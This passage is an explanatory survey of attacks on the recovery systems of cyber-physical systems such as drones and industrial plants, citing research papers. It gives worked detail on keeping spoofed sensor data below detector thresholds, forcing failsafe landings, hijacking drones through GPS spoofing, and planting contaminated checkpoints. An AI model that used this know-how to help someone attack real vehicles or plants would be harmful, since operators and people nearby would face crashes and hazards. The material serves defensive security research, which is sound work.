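# Attacks on learned recovery components in cyber-physical systems

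## How attacked control systems recover, and what recovery research assumes

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that computers control through sensors and actuators. Examples include drones, self-driving cars, power grids, chemical plants and insulin pumps. An attack on such a system differs from an ordinary computer intrusion because restoring the software does not undo the damage. By then, a drone may have left its course or a transformer may have overheated. A recovery component is any module that acts after an attack or fault to return the physical system to a safe or intended state.

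Engineers traditionally derived recovery components from a physical model, such as a drone's equations of motion. Increasingly, they train these components, usually neural networks, on recorded data or in simulation. An attacker could target a trained component's inputs, its training data or the processor it runs on. Researchers have studied the attacks that recovery has to undo far more than attacks on recovery itself.

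### The control loop

When a delivery drone flies in a straight line to its destination, the physical process is the drone in the air, whose position, speed and attitude (its tilt and heading) change with motor thrust, parcel weight and wind. Sensors measure parts of this process: GPS measures position, a gyroscope the rate of rotation, an accelerometer acceleration, a magnetometer heading, and a barometer altitude. These readings are noisy, so an estimator combines them into a state estimate, which is the drone's calculated position and motion. On drones the estimator is commonly an extended Kalman filter, which predicts the next state from a model of the drone's motion and then corrects the prediction with incoming readings. A controller compares the estimate with the planned path and computes commands, which the actuators (here the motors) carry out.

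The loop then repeats, many times per second. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey) that under the autopilot software PX4, the controllers that stabilise a drone run about 400 times per second, and those that follow the path run 100 to 250 times per second.

Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of resilience that carries the same label, writes the loop as three equations:

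$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad y_k = h(x_k, v_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(\hat{x}_k, r_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the true state at step $k$, $u_k$ the command, $w_k$ a disturbance such as wind, $y_k$ the sensor readings, $v_k$ their noise and $r_k$ the target. The functions $f$, $h$ and $\pi$ represent the physics, the sensors and the controller. The controller never has the true state, only the estimate $\hat{x}_k$, so anyone who can change the estimate can make the drone move.

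Suppose someone on the ground, without touching the drone's software, transmits counterfeit satellite signals that make its GPS receiver report a position twenty metres east of the true one. The filter's position estimate shifts east, and the controller flies the drone west to correct an error that does not exist. The estimate then shows the drone exactly on its path.

Dash and Pattabiraman (2025), in *Tutorial*, argue that a drone that lands on every alarm may come down somewhere dangerous, and that spare sensors are not a full solution because a physical attack can reach them too. A human operator may be too slow to help. Cardenas (2024), in a response to a US government request for information, gives the example of a self-driving car that crashes before a remote operator can step in, and argues for recovery algorithms that run automatically while the system is operating.

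### From the alarm to normal flight

Kong and Wang, in *Attack Recovery for Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe recovery as a timeline. The attack starts at $t_a$ and the detector raises an alarm at $t_d$. Without a response, the system drifts into an unsafe state at $t_u$. Recovery has to stop the drift before then and steer the system to a target state, which it reaches at $t_r$. The set of target states can be narrower than the set of states that are safe in normal operation. For example, a car is safe in its own lane as long as it can sense obstacles ahead, but once its readings may be false, staying in the lane is no longer safe and the target becomes the shoulder of the road.

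*Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2024) describes DeLorean, a system that carries out the whole recovery sequence on real drones, so it can serve as an example of how a spoofed drone recovers.

Recovery begins after a detector raises an alarm. It does so when the residual, the difference between the state a model predicts and the state the sensors indicate, exceeds a threshold. An attacker who shifts the reported position slowly can keep each residual small. Detectors counter this by adding up small residuals over time, which catches the drift after a delay. In Dash and colleagues' tests, a stealthy attack on the GPS alone ran for about 15 to 18 seconds before the alarm. When the attack hit every sensor at once, the detector raised the alarm in less than 3.3 seconds.

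An alarm doesn't identify which sensor to distrust, and the filter has already combined all the readings into one estimate. DeLorean compares each physical quantity with its value at the previous time step. If the change exceeds a limit in two successive comparisons, DeLorean treats the sensor behind that quantity as attacked. The limit is the median change in attack-free flights plus three standard deviations. For the spoofed drone, position and velocity would jump but the rotation rates would not, so DeLorean would remove the GPS from the loop. In simulation, this method identified the attacked sensors in 95% of cases on average, compared with 56% to 62.5% for three methods that only apply a threshold to each residual.

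The drone now has no measured position. State reconstruction fills the gap with values computed from stored data and a model. DeLorean keeps a running record of past states, discards the stretch in which the alarm went off, and takes the last state from before that stretch as its starting point. From there it calculates forward, using the commands that the motors received:

$$\hat{x}_{k+1} = f(\hat{x}_k, u_k) + w_k$$

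The symbols are those of the control loop above, except that $f$ is now DeLorean's approximate model of the drone and the disturbance $w_k$ is additive. DeLorean repeats the step until it reaches the present, then combines the computed position with live readings from the sensors that passed the diagnosis. Errors accumulate with each step, so an older starting point makes the result less accurate.

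Recovery control, which flies the drone back, depends on the diagnosis of which sensors are under attack. Dash and colleagues showed this in two flights with a real drone, attacking its GPS and accelerometer during take-off and again during landing. An earlier recovery controller, which discards every sensor as soon as the alarm sounds, sent the drone up to 18 metres instead of the planned 10 and landed it 15 metres from its destination. When only the two attacked sensors were removed, the drone stayed within 1.5 metres of its path during take-off and landed where it should. As is usual in this field, the team added the errors inside the autopilot's sensor code rather than transmitting false signals, so the flights test the recovery but not how hard the physical attack would be.

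The last step is the return to normal operation, and accounts of it are vague. In the drone flights, the attack simply stopped. Kong and Wang describe a switch from normal mode to recovery mode but no switch back. In *Cyber-physical system recovery from sensor attacks*, a September 2025 seminar at WSU Tri-Cities, the recovery controller keeps running until the system is safe. These accounts don't establish how long the drone should fly without GPS before using the receiver again, which would be useful information for an attacker with a transmitter.

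### Recovery with and without its own controller

*Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems*, a survey by Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), gives the fullest definition of recovery. Let $P$ be a condition that the target states satisfy. Recovery is a procedure that runs during operation, starts at a time $t_1$ when the physical state does not satisfy $P$, and aims to reach a state that does by some later time $t_2$. Optionally, it also keeps $P$ true until a time $t_3$. For a car, $P$ might require a speed of zero and a sideways position between 9 and 10 metres, where the shoulder is.

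The definition concerns only physical states. A car parked on the shoulder has recovered even if malware is still in its memory, but reinstalling the software does not count as recovery if the car is still heading for the ditch. The definition also takes $P$ as given. Cardenas considers this a weakness of existing methods, including his own, because designers have to choose the safe target states before the system goes into service, when they cannot know the circumstances of the attack.

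Lu and colleagues divide recovery methods by whether a separate controller takes over. In what they call shallow recovery, the ordinary controller keeps flying and the recovery module only repairs its inputs, for instance by putting the reconstructed position in place of the GPS reading. In deep recovery the system switches to a controller that exists for recovery alone. One common form of deep recovery solves an optimisation problem, choosing a sequence of commands that

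$$\text{minimises } J \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t, \quad x_t \in \mathcal{X}_{safe}, \quad x_T \in \mathcal{X}_{target}$$

The optimization finds the commands that minimize the objective while keeping the system safe at every step and bringing it into the target set by step $T$. The matrices $A$ and $B$ are the physical model, here a linear one, and the calculation starts from the reconstructed state. Lu and colleagues consider deep recovery the sounder of the two approaches because it deliberately drives the system to the target. They offer this as an intuition and call for a standard way to measure it.

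An older form of deep recovery is the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller with a simple, trusted backup and adds logic that switches between them. The high-performance controller is too complicated to verify. The backup is simple enough to verify but cannot do much beyond keeping the system stable. In a 2016 version by Abad and colleagues, which Lu and colleagues describe, the guarantee rests on a region of states

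$$\mathcal{R} = \{x \mid x^{T}Px < 1\}$$

where $P$ is now a matrix. The quantity $x^{T}Px$ behaves like stored energy, and under the backup controller it always falls. A system that starts inside $\mathcal{R}$ therefore never leaves it. While the backup holds the system there, the main controller reboots, which clears out whatever the attacker had loaded into it. A 2018 successor calculates how long the system would stay inside the region even with an adversary pushing as hard as the motors allow, and fits the reboots into those intervals. Physical inertia buys the time.

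Bulusu notes that Simplex protects the controller and its firmware but does not address false sensor readings. If both of a drone's controllers receive the same spoofed position, the backup will stabilise the drone around the wrong point.

### Where trained models replace physical ones

Every step between the alarm and the recovery commands has a version that uses a physical model and a version that uses a trained one. This table gives examples of the kinds that Lu and colleagues describe.

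| Step | With a physical model | With a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Threshold on the residual | Network that separates normal from abnormal states |
| Choosing which sensors to distrust | Residual for each sensor | Recurrent network that lowers the weight of suspicious sensors |
| State reconstruction | Equations of motion, run forward from a stored state | Network that forecasts the missing values |
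| Recovery control | Linear programming, linear-quadratic or model predictive control | Network that outputs a command sequence, or a policy from reinforcement learning |

(Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule from states to commands, by trial and reward.)

The right-hand column exists mainly because nobody has the equations for the left-hand one. A manufacturer may know the general form of a drone's dynamics but not the coefficients, or the system may be a power grid whose behaviour depends on equipment that nobody has fully modelled. Even good equations become inaccurate as a system changes. Bulusu points to payloads and draining batteries, both of which change how a drone responds. Nonlinearity is another reason, because the early optimisation methods assume linear dynamics. Kong and Wang note that the guarantee of one of these methods holds only while the linear model stays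 within an error bound of the real system. Some engineers extend physical models to nonlinear systems by repeatedly recomputing a local approximation, whereas a neural network can fit the nonlinear dynamics directly, given enough data.

Lu and colleagues observe that recovery methods usually come with a proof that the system reaches its target when the dynamics are known, but usually not when they are unknown. Kong and Wang add that getting a data-driven controller to meet safety requirements is already very difficult in normal operation. In Simplex, engineers rely on the backup because they can verify it, but a neural network in that role may well be the hardest part of the system to verify.

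### How an attacker gets in, and what the attacker knows

An attacker can reach a learned recovery component by three routes. One is the physical signal that a sensor reads, as with the spoofed GPS. Tampering with this signal requires no access to the computer. It is an observation attack, which changes what the controller or estimator receives but not its code or parameters. Recovery still depends on sensors, so this route stays open. DeLorean, for example, discards the GPS but still reads the gyroscope, and its stored states also came from sensors.

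An attacker can also target the data or the training process. Poisoning means corrupting the data or environment from which a component learns, and a backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Forecasting networks for state reconstruction need recordings of the system in normal operation, so someone has to confirm that the recordings are trustworthy. Some of the methods that Lu and colleagues cover also keep updating their models during operation, using readings judged trustworthy, so a false reading that passed the check would affect the model itself. The survey lists sensors, controllers, actuators and the channels between them as targets, but not training data.

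The remaining route is to attack the software or hardware on which the component runs. The Stuxnet worm did this by reprogramming the industrial controllers of Iranian centrifuges. Bulusu also lists voltage glitches, which make a microcontroller skip instructions, and remote updates, which let more machines change the code. Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for the hardware and software they assume an attacker cannot alter. Designers decide whether to include the recovery module in this base, but including it is hard to justify if it shares a processor with the compromised autopilot.

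Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the target's internals, such as a neural network's architecture and parameters, while a black-box attacker has to work from its inputs and outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge of the internals. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to overcome it. Knowledge of the target is separate from knowledge of the defence, so an attacker may have every parameter of a drone's controller and not know that a detector is monitoring the residuals.

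In Bulusu's formulation of the stealthy attack, the attacker chooses false readings so that the shift they cause in the residual, $\Delta r_k$, satisfies $\|\Delta r_k\| \le \tau$, where $\tau$ is the alarm threshold. To do this, the attacker needs the system's model to simulate what the estimator will compute. In the recovery literature, "white-box" and "black-box" often describe something other than the attacker's knowledge. Lu and colleagues, for example, use them for whether the designer of the recovery method knows the system's dynamics.

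### The assumption that the recovery module is safe

The recovery designs that Lu and colleagues review tend to assume that the attacker leaves one part alone. In the 2016 Simplex design, only the main controller is vulnerable and the sensors stay intact. A widely used method for storing past states assumes that the store remains uncorrupted. Lu and colleagues write that all the recovery papers assume that the recovery module is "perfectly safe and doing exactly what people designed", and that none considers its vulnerability.

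That claim is strong, but it has less support than its wording suggests. It appears in the discussion of future directions as an example of an assumption that may be too ideal. The survey's tables list the attacks each paper considers and what it assumes about the dynamics, but they don't record whether it examined the security of its own recovery module. However, the survey's authors wrote several of the reviewed papers, so they are in a good position to know what those papers assumed.

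The sample is 30 papers from 2014 to 2023: 16 on shallow recovery, 12 on deep recovery (11 in one place in the text) and two on related questions. The named venues include the real-time systems conferences RTSS and RTAS, the control conference CDC and several IEEE journals on control and industry, but no security conference. No search procedure is given. The tables omit at least one relevant system, PID-Piper, which uses a learned controller to recover drones and rovers and appeared at a dependability conference in 2021. The sample is therefore decent evidence that researchers in control and real-time systems routinely treated the recovery module as safe. It cannot show that nobody had attacked one, especially in the security community, where one would first look for such attacks.

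No later survey appears to have repeated the check. Bulusu names four gaps in resilience research, including machine-learned control without stability guarantees, but not the security of the recovery module. *A Review of Resilience Enhancement Techniques for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gomez-Cabrera, Escamilla-Ambrosio and Al Faruque, 2025) singles out the need for integrated and adaptive solutions. Zhang and colleagues searched the main security conferences and selected 121 papers from 2015 to 2025, but they studied how sensor attacks travel through a vehicle's navigation software.

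The threat models of individual projects are more informative, and most still make the assumption. Dash and colleagues exclude attacks on the vehicle's software and communication channels from DeLorean's scope because, they say, existing techniques can handle them. They also assume that each flight begins in a place free of attack. *Crash, Fail-safe, or Recover* (Dash and Pattabiraman, 2025), a set of conference session slides, also excludes network and software vulnerabilities. The WSU Tri-Cities seminar assumes a detector that can identify which sensor the attacker hit and when the attack began.

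There are recent exceptions. SpecGuard, a 2024 system from Dash and Pattabiraman's group, trains its recovery policy against manipulated sensor readings, so the designers of at least one learned module have considered false inputs. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) treats systems that move between discrete states, and looks for recovery paths that avoid any state in which the attacker could interfere again. This protects the recovery path rather than the module that computes it. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) comes closest to addressing the survey's complaint. It outlines how to make the recovery architecture itself more secure, but leaves the evaluation to future work.

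## The alarm that starts recovery: delaying it and setting it off

A recovery component does nothing until a detector raises the alarm, so an attacker can defeat it by manipulating the alarm. A late alarm may leave the component too little time to repair the problem, while a false one causes the component itself to do damage, by landing a healthy drone or stopping a working factory. Most of the evidence on both attacks comes from detectors that use physical models and from recovery procedures that follow fixed rules. Researchers have also fooled trained detectors, but only in systems without a trained recovery component.

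### How a detector adds up small errors

The cumulative-sum detector is a common way of adding up small residuals over time. At each step $k$ it adds the size of the residual $r_k$ to a running total and subtracts a constant $b$:

$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + |r_k| - b)$$

The alarm sounds when $S_k$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The constant $b$ is an allowance for ordinary error. Because sensors are noisy and models are imperfect, the residual is rarely zero even when there is no attack. Without the allowance, $S_k$ would only grow, and every long flight would trigger a false alarm.

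An attacker can also add false data up to the allowance $b$ at every step without raising the detector's total. Suppose $b$ is 0.1 metres and a spoofer keeps the GPS reading exactly 0.1 metres from the predicted position, always on the same side. Each step adds 0.1 to the total and subtracts 0.1 again, so the total stays at zero. The estimator still uses the reading, and with a gain of 0.5 it moves its estimate halfway from the predicted position to the measured one, which is 5 centimetres per update. At 10 updates a second, the estimate drifts by 0.5 metres per second. After 30 seconds it is 15 metres wrong, and the controller has flown the drone 15 metres off its path.

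A real attacker would do somewhat worse, because staying exactly at the allowance requires knowing what the estimator will predict, and noise pushes some residuals over the line. But the detector does not require perfection. As long as no alarm has sounded after $n$ steps, the residuals satisfy

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} |r_k| \le nb + \tau$$

In this simple filter with gain $K$, the attacker can therefore shift the estimate by up to $K(nb + \tau)$. With a threshold of 2 metres, the shift can reach 16 metres after 30 seconds. The threshold accounts for 1 metre of this and the allowance for the other 15, which grows for as long as the attack lasts.

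Some vehicle detectors use a cruder rule. They add up the errors over a fixed window of a few seconds, compare the sum with a threshold, and reset it to zero, which erases any error the attack had added.

### Staying below the threshold

In *Out of Control*, Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2019) attacked two windowed detectors on a real drone, a real rover and a simulated vehicle of each type. One detector uses the residuals of an extended Kalman filter. The other compares the vehicle's behaviour with a linear model fitted to recorded missions, so it is learned in a weak sense, though it is not a neural network. The journal version, *Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques* (2020), covers eight vehicles, three real and five simulated.

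The attacker in these experiments can watch the control signals and replace software libraries that the autopilot loads, but cannot alter the firmware. The malicious library stands in for acoustic interference with the sensors. The attacker first records missions and fits a copy of the vehicle's model to the data, and five to seven missions were enough for this. The attacker then uses the copy and the recordings to work out the detector's window and threshold. During the attack, the library calculates the detector's accumulated error and stops injecting false data when that error nears the threshold.

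The limits left attackers plenty of room. For a real drone running the ArduPilot autopilot, the linear-model detector tolerated a summed yaw error of 60 degrees in a two-second window. The researchers derived these limits from normal missions, and another engineer might have set them lower. False data pushed the vehicles 8 to 15 metres off course on missions of 35 to 50 metres. In simulation, the deviation grew almost in proportion to distance and reached 160 metres on a five-kilometre flight. A second attack, which held back sensor data in short bursts, didn't push vehicles off course but made missions 30% to 68% longer.

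The third attack begins when the drone changes mode, for example from level flight to landing. Both detectors predict these transitions badly, with errors of up to 14 degrees on the real drones. Their thresholds therefore have to be loose enough not to flag the transitions, which lets an attacker hide a much larger disturbance during them. Attacks at landing crashed the real drones in 8 of 15 missions, and attacks at take-off and landing crashed the simulated ones in 24 of 30. The lightest drone, at 150 grams, crashed in 4 of its 5 missions.

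Recovery usually begins with a change of mode, and landing is one of the most common fallbacks, so a detector with this weakness would be least sensitive just as the drone starts an emergency landing. The experiments used planned take-offs and landings, so nobody has shown this for an emergency landing, but the physics of the transition is much the same.

*Learn-to-Recover*, which Fei and colleagues published in 2019, adds learned recovery to drones using reinforcement-learning policies. Dash and colleagues argue that it is open to the same attacks because it also compares deviations with a threshold. Their argument is plausible, since a recovery policy cannot respond to an attack that never sets it off, but they did not test the attacks on this system.

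### Trained detectors and trained attackers

One kind of trained detector is a network that reproduces normal sensor readings. It learns which readings usually occur together, and its reconstruction error is used as the residual. If a pump reports "off" while the tank behind it keeps emptying, those readings should be hard to reconstruct, and the large error raises the alarm.

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) describes how manipulated sensor data made detectors of this type miss an attack in progress. Its black-box attacks worked against autoencoders (which compress the readings and rebuild them), recurrent networks and convolutional networks. The attacks were also run in real time on an industrial testbed. Because they carry over from one design to another, keeping the architecture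 secret or replacing it gives little protection. The detectors date from before 2020, and newer ones may do better, but a detector that accepts whatever looks normal will still accept an attack disguised as normal data.

The attacker can also use learning. *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (Erba, Castellanos and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who suspends a drone's motion sensor with a single message on the drone's internal wiring. The attacker could send the message from a malicious component planted in the supply chain, or possibly by radio interference, which the team demonstrated on a laboratory circuit. The attacker doesn't choose the false readings. Depending on the sensor model, the suspended sensor returns a constant, noise, its last reading or nothing.

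To steer the drone with this attack, the team trained a reinforcement-learning agent in simulation. At each step, the agent decides only whether to suppress the sensor. It earns reward for bringing the drone closer to a chosen point and keeping it upright, and loses reward when the drone follows its planned route, flips over or triggers the autopilot's failsafe. The failsafe lands the drone when the Kalman filter's residuals stay too high for more than a second. After 19 hours and a million training steps, the agent could push the drone to the left or right of its route without triggering the failsafe.

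The paper supports this with sample flights rather than a success rate. The agent also had information a real attacker would struggle to get, including the drone's exact position and the speed of every motor. The failsafe it learned to avoid triggering is a threshold rule, not a trained detector. Still, the reward function needs only a penalty for raising the alarm, so the same method could in principle be used against any detector the attacker can simulate.

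The team also tried the suspension attack against M2MON, a security monitor that checks how the flight computer accesses its hardware. M2MON's classification accuracy was 0.999988 in normal operation and 0.0002 during the attack, when the computer was still requesting sensor data in the usual pattern. No full version of M2MON exists for the current autopilot, so the team rebuilt its checks and tested them on one flight controller.

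### Alarms that come too late

Even a prompt alarm can be useless. In a separate set of simulated flights, Erba and colleagues disrupted the motion sensor for just one second and recorded whether the failsafe responded:

| What the autopilot received for one second | Failsafe triggered | Outcome of 11 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Last real reading, repeated | 11 times, after 5.0 s on average | 11 landings |
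| A constant wrong value | 11 times, after 1.2 s | 11 crashes |
| Random values | 3 times, after 1.8 s on average | 8 crashes, 3 completed missions |
| Nothing | Never | 11 crashes |

With the constant value, the failsafe triggered after 1.2 seconds, close to the one-second minimum its design allows. The drone still crashed every time, a little over three seconds later. The only safe landings came with the slowest detections, so detection time alone is a misleading measure of how well the failsafe protects the drone.

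What counts is how much room is left when recovery starts. A vehicle travelling at speed $v$ that can brake at $a$ needs $v^2/2a$ metres to stop. If an obstacle is $d$ metres away, the longest delay it can afford is

$$t_{max} = \frac{d - v^2/2a}{v}$$

At 10 metres per second, with braking of 5 m/s² and a gap of 15 metres, the vehicle needs 10 metres to stop. The remaining 5 metres last half a second, and an alarm that comes any later than that comes too late. An attacker can also leave the alarm alone and change the other terms. If false readings make the vehicle go at 12 metres per second instead of 10, it needs 14.4 metres to stop, and the affordable delay drops to a twentieth of a second. (Delay does other harm too, since corrupted readings may enter the stored data from which the system will rebuild its state.)

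In *RISK*, Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026) present a tool that searches industrial plants for this weakness. Their attacker has remote access to a programmable logic controller, the small computer that runs valves, pumps and robots, and can change some of its variables within the plant's permitted limits. The attacker cannot alter the detector or the recovery procedure, and loses access as soon as the alarm sounds, after which recovery runs as designed.

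The study defines success by the plant's state $x_d$ at detection. That state is recoverable if the plant's existing recovery procedure, started from $x_d$, reaches its goal within its time limit without breaking a safety constraint. Otherwise it is too late to recover, because the procedure either cannot finish in time or causes a new hazard while fixing the old one.

An attack on a water tank is an example of the first kind. The water normally stands at level 80, the alarm sounds at 90 and the tank overflows at 100. The attacker raises the level slowly, then opens the inflow fully and shuts off the drain just before the alarm. Because the controller checks the level only at intervals, the water is already at 96 when recovery begins. The inlet valve takes about three seconds to close, while the level rises about 1.5 units per second. The alarm worked and the response was correct, but the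 water reaches 100.5 and the tank overflows.

A crane in a miniature factory fails in the same way as the braking vehicle. The attacker raises its speed from 0.30 to 0.42 metres per second as it approaches a shelf. When the alarm sounds, the crane is 35 millimetres from the shelf. It needs 43 millimetres to stop, 21 before the brakes act and 22 while braking, so it hits the shelf. At its original speed, with the same reaction time, it would have stopped in about 26 millimetres, before reaching the shelf.

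To set off the alarm, the attacker lowers the air pressure in a robot's gripper. When recovery restores the pressure, the pressure briefly overshoots, and the gripper crushes the part it was supposed to hold.

RISK finds such cases in four steps:

1. It extracts the plant's rules from the controller's program, the alarm settings and the recovery instructions.
2. It uses operating logs to measure how close the plant comes to each limit, how fast it gets there and how quickly recovery pulls it back.
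3. A language model (GPT-4) proposes sequences of manipulations aimed at the places where the margin is thin. The tool rejects proposals that break the attacker's limits and runs the rest on a software copy of the controller.
4. It checks each run to see whether recovery finished safely.

The language model only suggests attacks, and a simulation of the plant shows whether they work. The team then repeated the confirmed attacks with real controllers in the loop.

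On three testbeds (the miniature factory, a chemical process and a water treatment plant, the last two with simulated physics), 392 of 517 scenarios reached a state where it was too late to recover. Recovery could not succeed in 222 of them and caused a new hazard in the other 170. Because the search was looking for failures, this 76% does not estimate the share of attacks on a plant that would defeat recovery. Two existing attack generators that did not aim at the recovery margin produced such states in only 7% and 8% of their scenarios. When RISK's language model received the goal but neither the extracted rules nor the patterns from the logs, the rate fell to 14%. Most of the tool's success comes from documents that a plant's operator has but outsiders usually lack.

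Abbas and colleagues tested whether better detection would help by replaying the 392 successful attacks with two published detectors switched on. One raised the alarm in time for recovery in only 28% of cases and the other in only 20%.

They also applied the tool to the steam boiler of a working fertilizer plant, using the plant's own program and 12 days of logs without touching the live system. In the scenario it found, the attacker gradually raises the burner from 60% to 80%, which lowers the boiler's water level, and then closes the feedwater valve just before the alarm. Recovery cuts the burner and calls for more water, but the level keeps falling until the emergency protection shuts the boiler down. The plant's engineers confirmed the problem and changed their guidance to include earlier intervention and checks that the valves respond.

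All of these recovery procedures were fixed rules. A trained recovery policy would be under the same constraint, because it cannot brake harder than the brakes allow. If its training never included states so close to the limit, its behaviour there would also be hard to predict.

### Forcing the fallback

In the fertilizer plant, the attack ended in a safe but unplanned shutdown. Some attackers want only such a shutdown, so they try to trip the detector instead of hiding from it.

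A brief attack can be enough to trigger the failsafe. In the simulated flights where the sensor repeated its last reading, one second of interference ended every mission. The drone landed intact but not where its operator wanted, having strayed almost 17 metres on average along one axis before the failsafe triggered. Dash and colleagues caused the same effect by accident when some of their larger injections pushed the drone so far off course that its failsafe landed it. They list this as a limitation because the attack had missed its goal, but note that an attacker could use it to bring a drone down at a convenient place.

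Hijackers can also use the failsafe to steer a drone. When someone starts to spoof a drone's GPS, the receiver may briefly lose its position. Most consumer drones won't fly on autopilot without GPS, because motion sensors alone are too inaccurate, so they either land or switch to a mode that works without it. Those that stay in the air differ in what they do when a GPS signal returns, and that signal may be the spoofer's. *Tractor Beam* (Noh, Kwon and colleagues, 2019) describes a separate hijacking strategy for each type of drone. In field experiments and simulations with four popular models, the strategies could move the drones in any direction with high accuracy. They were meant for removing intruding drones without crashing them, but would work equally well for a thief. The firmware has probably changed since then, but a documented failsafe is still predictable, and how a drone resumes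 normal flight matters as much as how it enters the failsafe.

A forced stop can also be dangerous itself. One robot in the miniature factory carries workpieces to a kiln, and an emergency stop during a transfer can make it drop the workpiece.

An attacker who can trigger the fallback once can probably do it again. Suppose one second of interference puts a drone into recovery for ten seconds before it returns to normal. An attacker who interferes for one second in every eleven can keep it in recovery for most of the flight. Each cycle also adds two mode changes, when the windowed detectors were weakest. Control engineers often prevent rapid switching by requiring a system to stay in each mode for a minimum time, but a longer minimum for the fallback also increases the downtime an attacker can cause with each false alarm.

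It is unclear how much damage repeated switching does in practice. RISK rules it out by assuming that the attacker loses access at the first alarm. That assumption is reasonable for an attacker who entered through the plant's network, but not for one using a radio transmitter outside the fence, because an alarm cannot disconnect the transmitter.

### What a lower threshold costs

A more sensitive detector can raise the alarm sooner. In the GPS example, halving the threshold from 2 metres to 1 helps against an attacker who acts quickly. If the residual stays at 0.2 metres, the total grows by 0.1 per update, and the alarm comes after 1.1 seconds instead of 2.1. That is still too late for the vehicle that could tolerate only half a second of delay, but it might be soon enough for other systems.

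The same change helps an attacker who wants the drone to land. Holding the GPS reading 0.5 metres from the prediction now sets off the alarm in 0.3 seconds instead of 0.6. The change barely hinders the slow attacker, whose largest hidden shift over 30 seconds falls from 16 metres to 15.5.

Stopping the slow attack requires lowering the allowance $b$. Halving it to 0.05 metres, with the threshold back at 2, cuts the hidden shift to 8.5 metres. But the allowance has to stay above the average residual of normal flight. If wind and noise produce an average residual of 0.06 metres, the total rises by 0.01 per update and passes the threshold after about 20 seconds with no attacker present. Operators who get frequent false alarms are likely to loosen the settings again, and an attacker can encourage this by causing more false alarms.

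A more accurate model eases this dilemma because its normal errors are smaller, so the detector can use a smaller allowance. Dash and colleagues simulated a rover with much tighter limits, taken from an earlier study of a different vehicle, and their false-data attack pushed it only 4 metres off course over a 50-metre mission. They also tested Savior, an attack detector for drones that accumulates errors over the whole mission instead of resetting after each window. The attack still went unnoticed but caused only half the deviation. They suggest thresholds that adapt to the flight mode and windows of varying length, but leave both for future work.

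The largest measured improvement comes from Abbas and colleagues. They strengthened each testbed with earlier alarms, limits on how fast actuators may change and recovery that escalates in stages. When they reran the same 517 scenarios, the number that ended too late to recover fell from 392 to 111. They chose the changes in advance and did not tailor them to the attacks, which makes the result more credible. However, they did not use RISK to search for new attacks on the strengthened plants. An attacker who knew about the new limits would plan around them, so 111 is best read as a minimum. They also report only the combined effect, so the contribution of the rate limits is unknown. They warn that early alarms can increase false positives but don't measure how many the strengthened plants would raise.

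Requiring confirmation from independent sensors has even less experimental support, since none of these experiments made a second sensor's agreement a condition for starting recovery. If the drone lands only when GPS and camera both look wrong, forcing a landing becomes harder, but an attacker can delay the alarm by keeping one of them looking normal. If either sensor can trigger the landing, delaying the alarm becomes harder but forcing a landing becomes easier. A staged response could ease this tradeoff by slowing the vehicle when one sensor looks wrong and landing it only when a second confirms the problem. A slower vehicle needs less room to stop, so waiting for confirmation is less risky, and a false alarm delays the mission rather than ending it.

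## Rebuilding the state from stored data and learned predictions

State reconstruction stops using the distrusted sensor, so a spoofed GPS signal can no longer directly shift the drone's calculated position. But the stored records that replace the sensor's readings also came from sensors, and the system saved the latest ones before the alarm, when the attack may already have begun.

### The checkpointing protocol

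An office computer that crashes can go back to a saved copy of its files, but a vehicle can't go back to where it was ten seconds ago without driving there, and some chemical processes can't be reversed at all. In *Cyber-Physical System Checkpointing and Recovery* (2018), Kong, Xu and colleagues therefore take an old record of the physical state and calculate forward from it to the present. DeLorean's reconstruction is a later version of the same idea.

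At every sampling period, their protocol saves the estimated state and the command. The new record goes into a buffer and waits there for $N$ periods, the amount of data the detector needs to reach a verdict. If no alarm sounds in that time, the protocol accepts the record as correct and deletes the one before it. The system therefore always holds one accepted record, which is $N$ periods old. When the alarm does sound, the system distrusts the buffered states and computes the present state from the accepted one:

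$$\hat{x}_k = A^N \bar{x}_{k-N} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} A^{i-1} B u_{k-i}$$

The first term carries the old state $\bar{x}_{k-N}$ forward as if the controller had issued no commands since. The sum adds the effect of each command $u$ the controller issued in that time. The result replaces only the quantities that depend on an attacked sensor, and live readings supply the rest.

The controller then keeps running on predictions for another $M$ periods. An error bound that grows with every step limits $M$. When the bound exceeds what the system can tolerate, the controller has to stop relying on predictions, and the system may need to reset the sensor, which can mean pausing the plant. If the detector is slow, some of this error builds up before recovery starts, so a larger $N$ leaves a smaller $M$.

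In simulation, false speed readings made a controller slow a motor to a quarter of its target speed. With recovery on, the motor returned to the target and drifted from it only slowly until the attack ended. The team also built a small vehicle from Lego motors and fixed the reading of its left speed sensor at a high value. The controller stopped the left wheel in response, so the vehicle kept turning. Recovery began one second into the attack and brought the two wheels back to nearly the same speed.

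In this threat model, the attacker can change or block sensor readings but cannot tamper with the actuators or the stored history. Secure memory stops an attacker from altering records after the system has written them, but it doesn't stop the system from storing false sensor readings in the first place.

### What a contaminated record costs

Suppose the buffer covers 5 seconds and the alarm comes 8 seconds after the attack begins. The oldest record in the buffer dates from 3 seconds into the attack, and the system has already deleted the clean ones. Every remaining record is contaminated, yet the protocol treats the oldest as correct. The attacker only had to stay under the detector's threshold for longer than the buffer lasts. A longer buffer would help, but recovery would then start from an older state and have to predict over a longer period.

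How much harm a bad record does depends on the physics. Kong and colleagues give the error of the reconstructed quantities as

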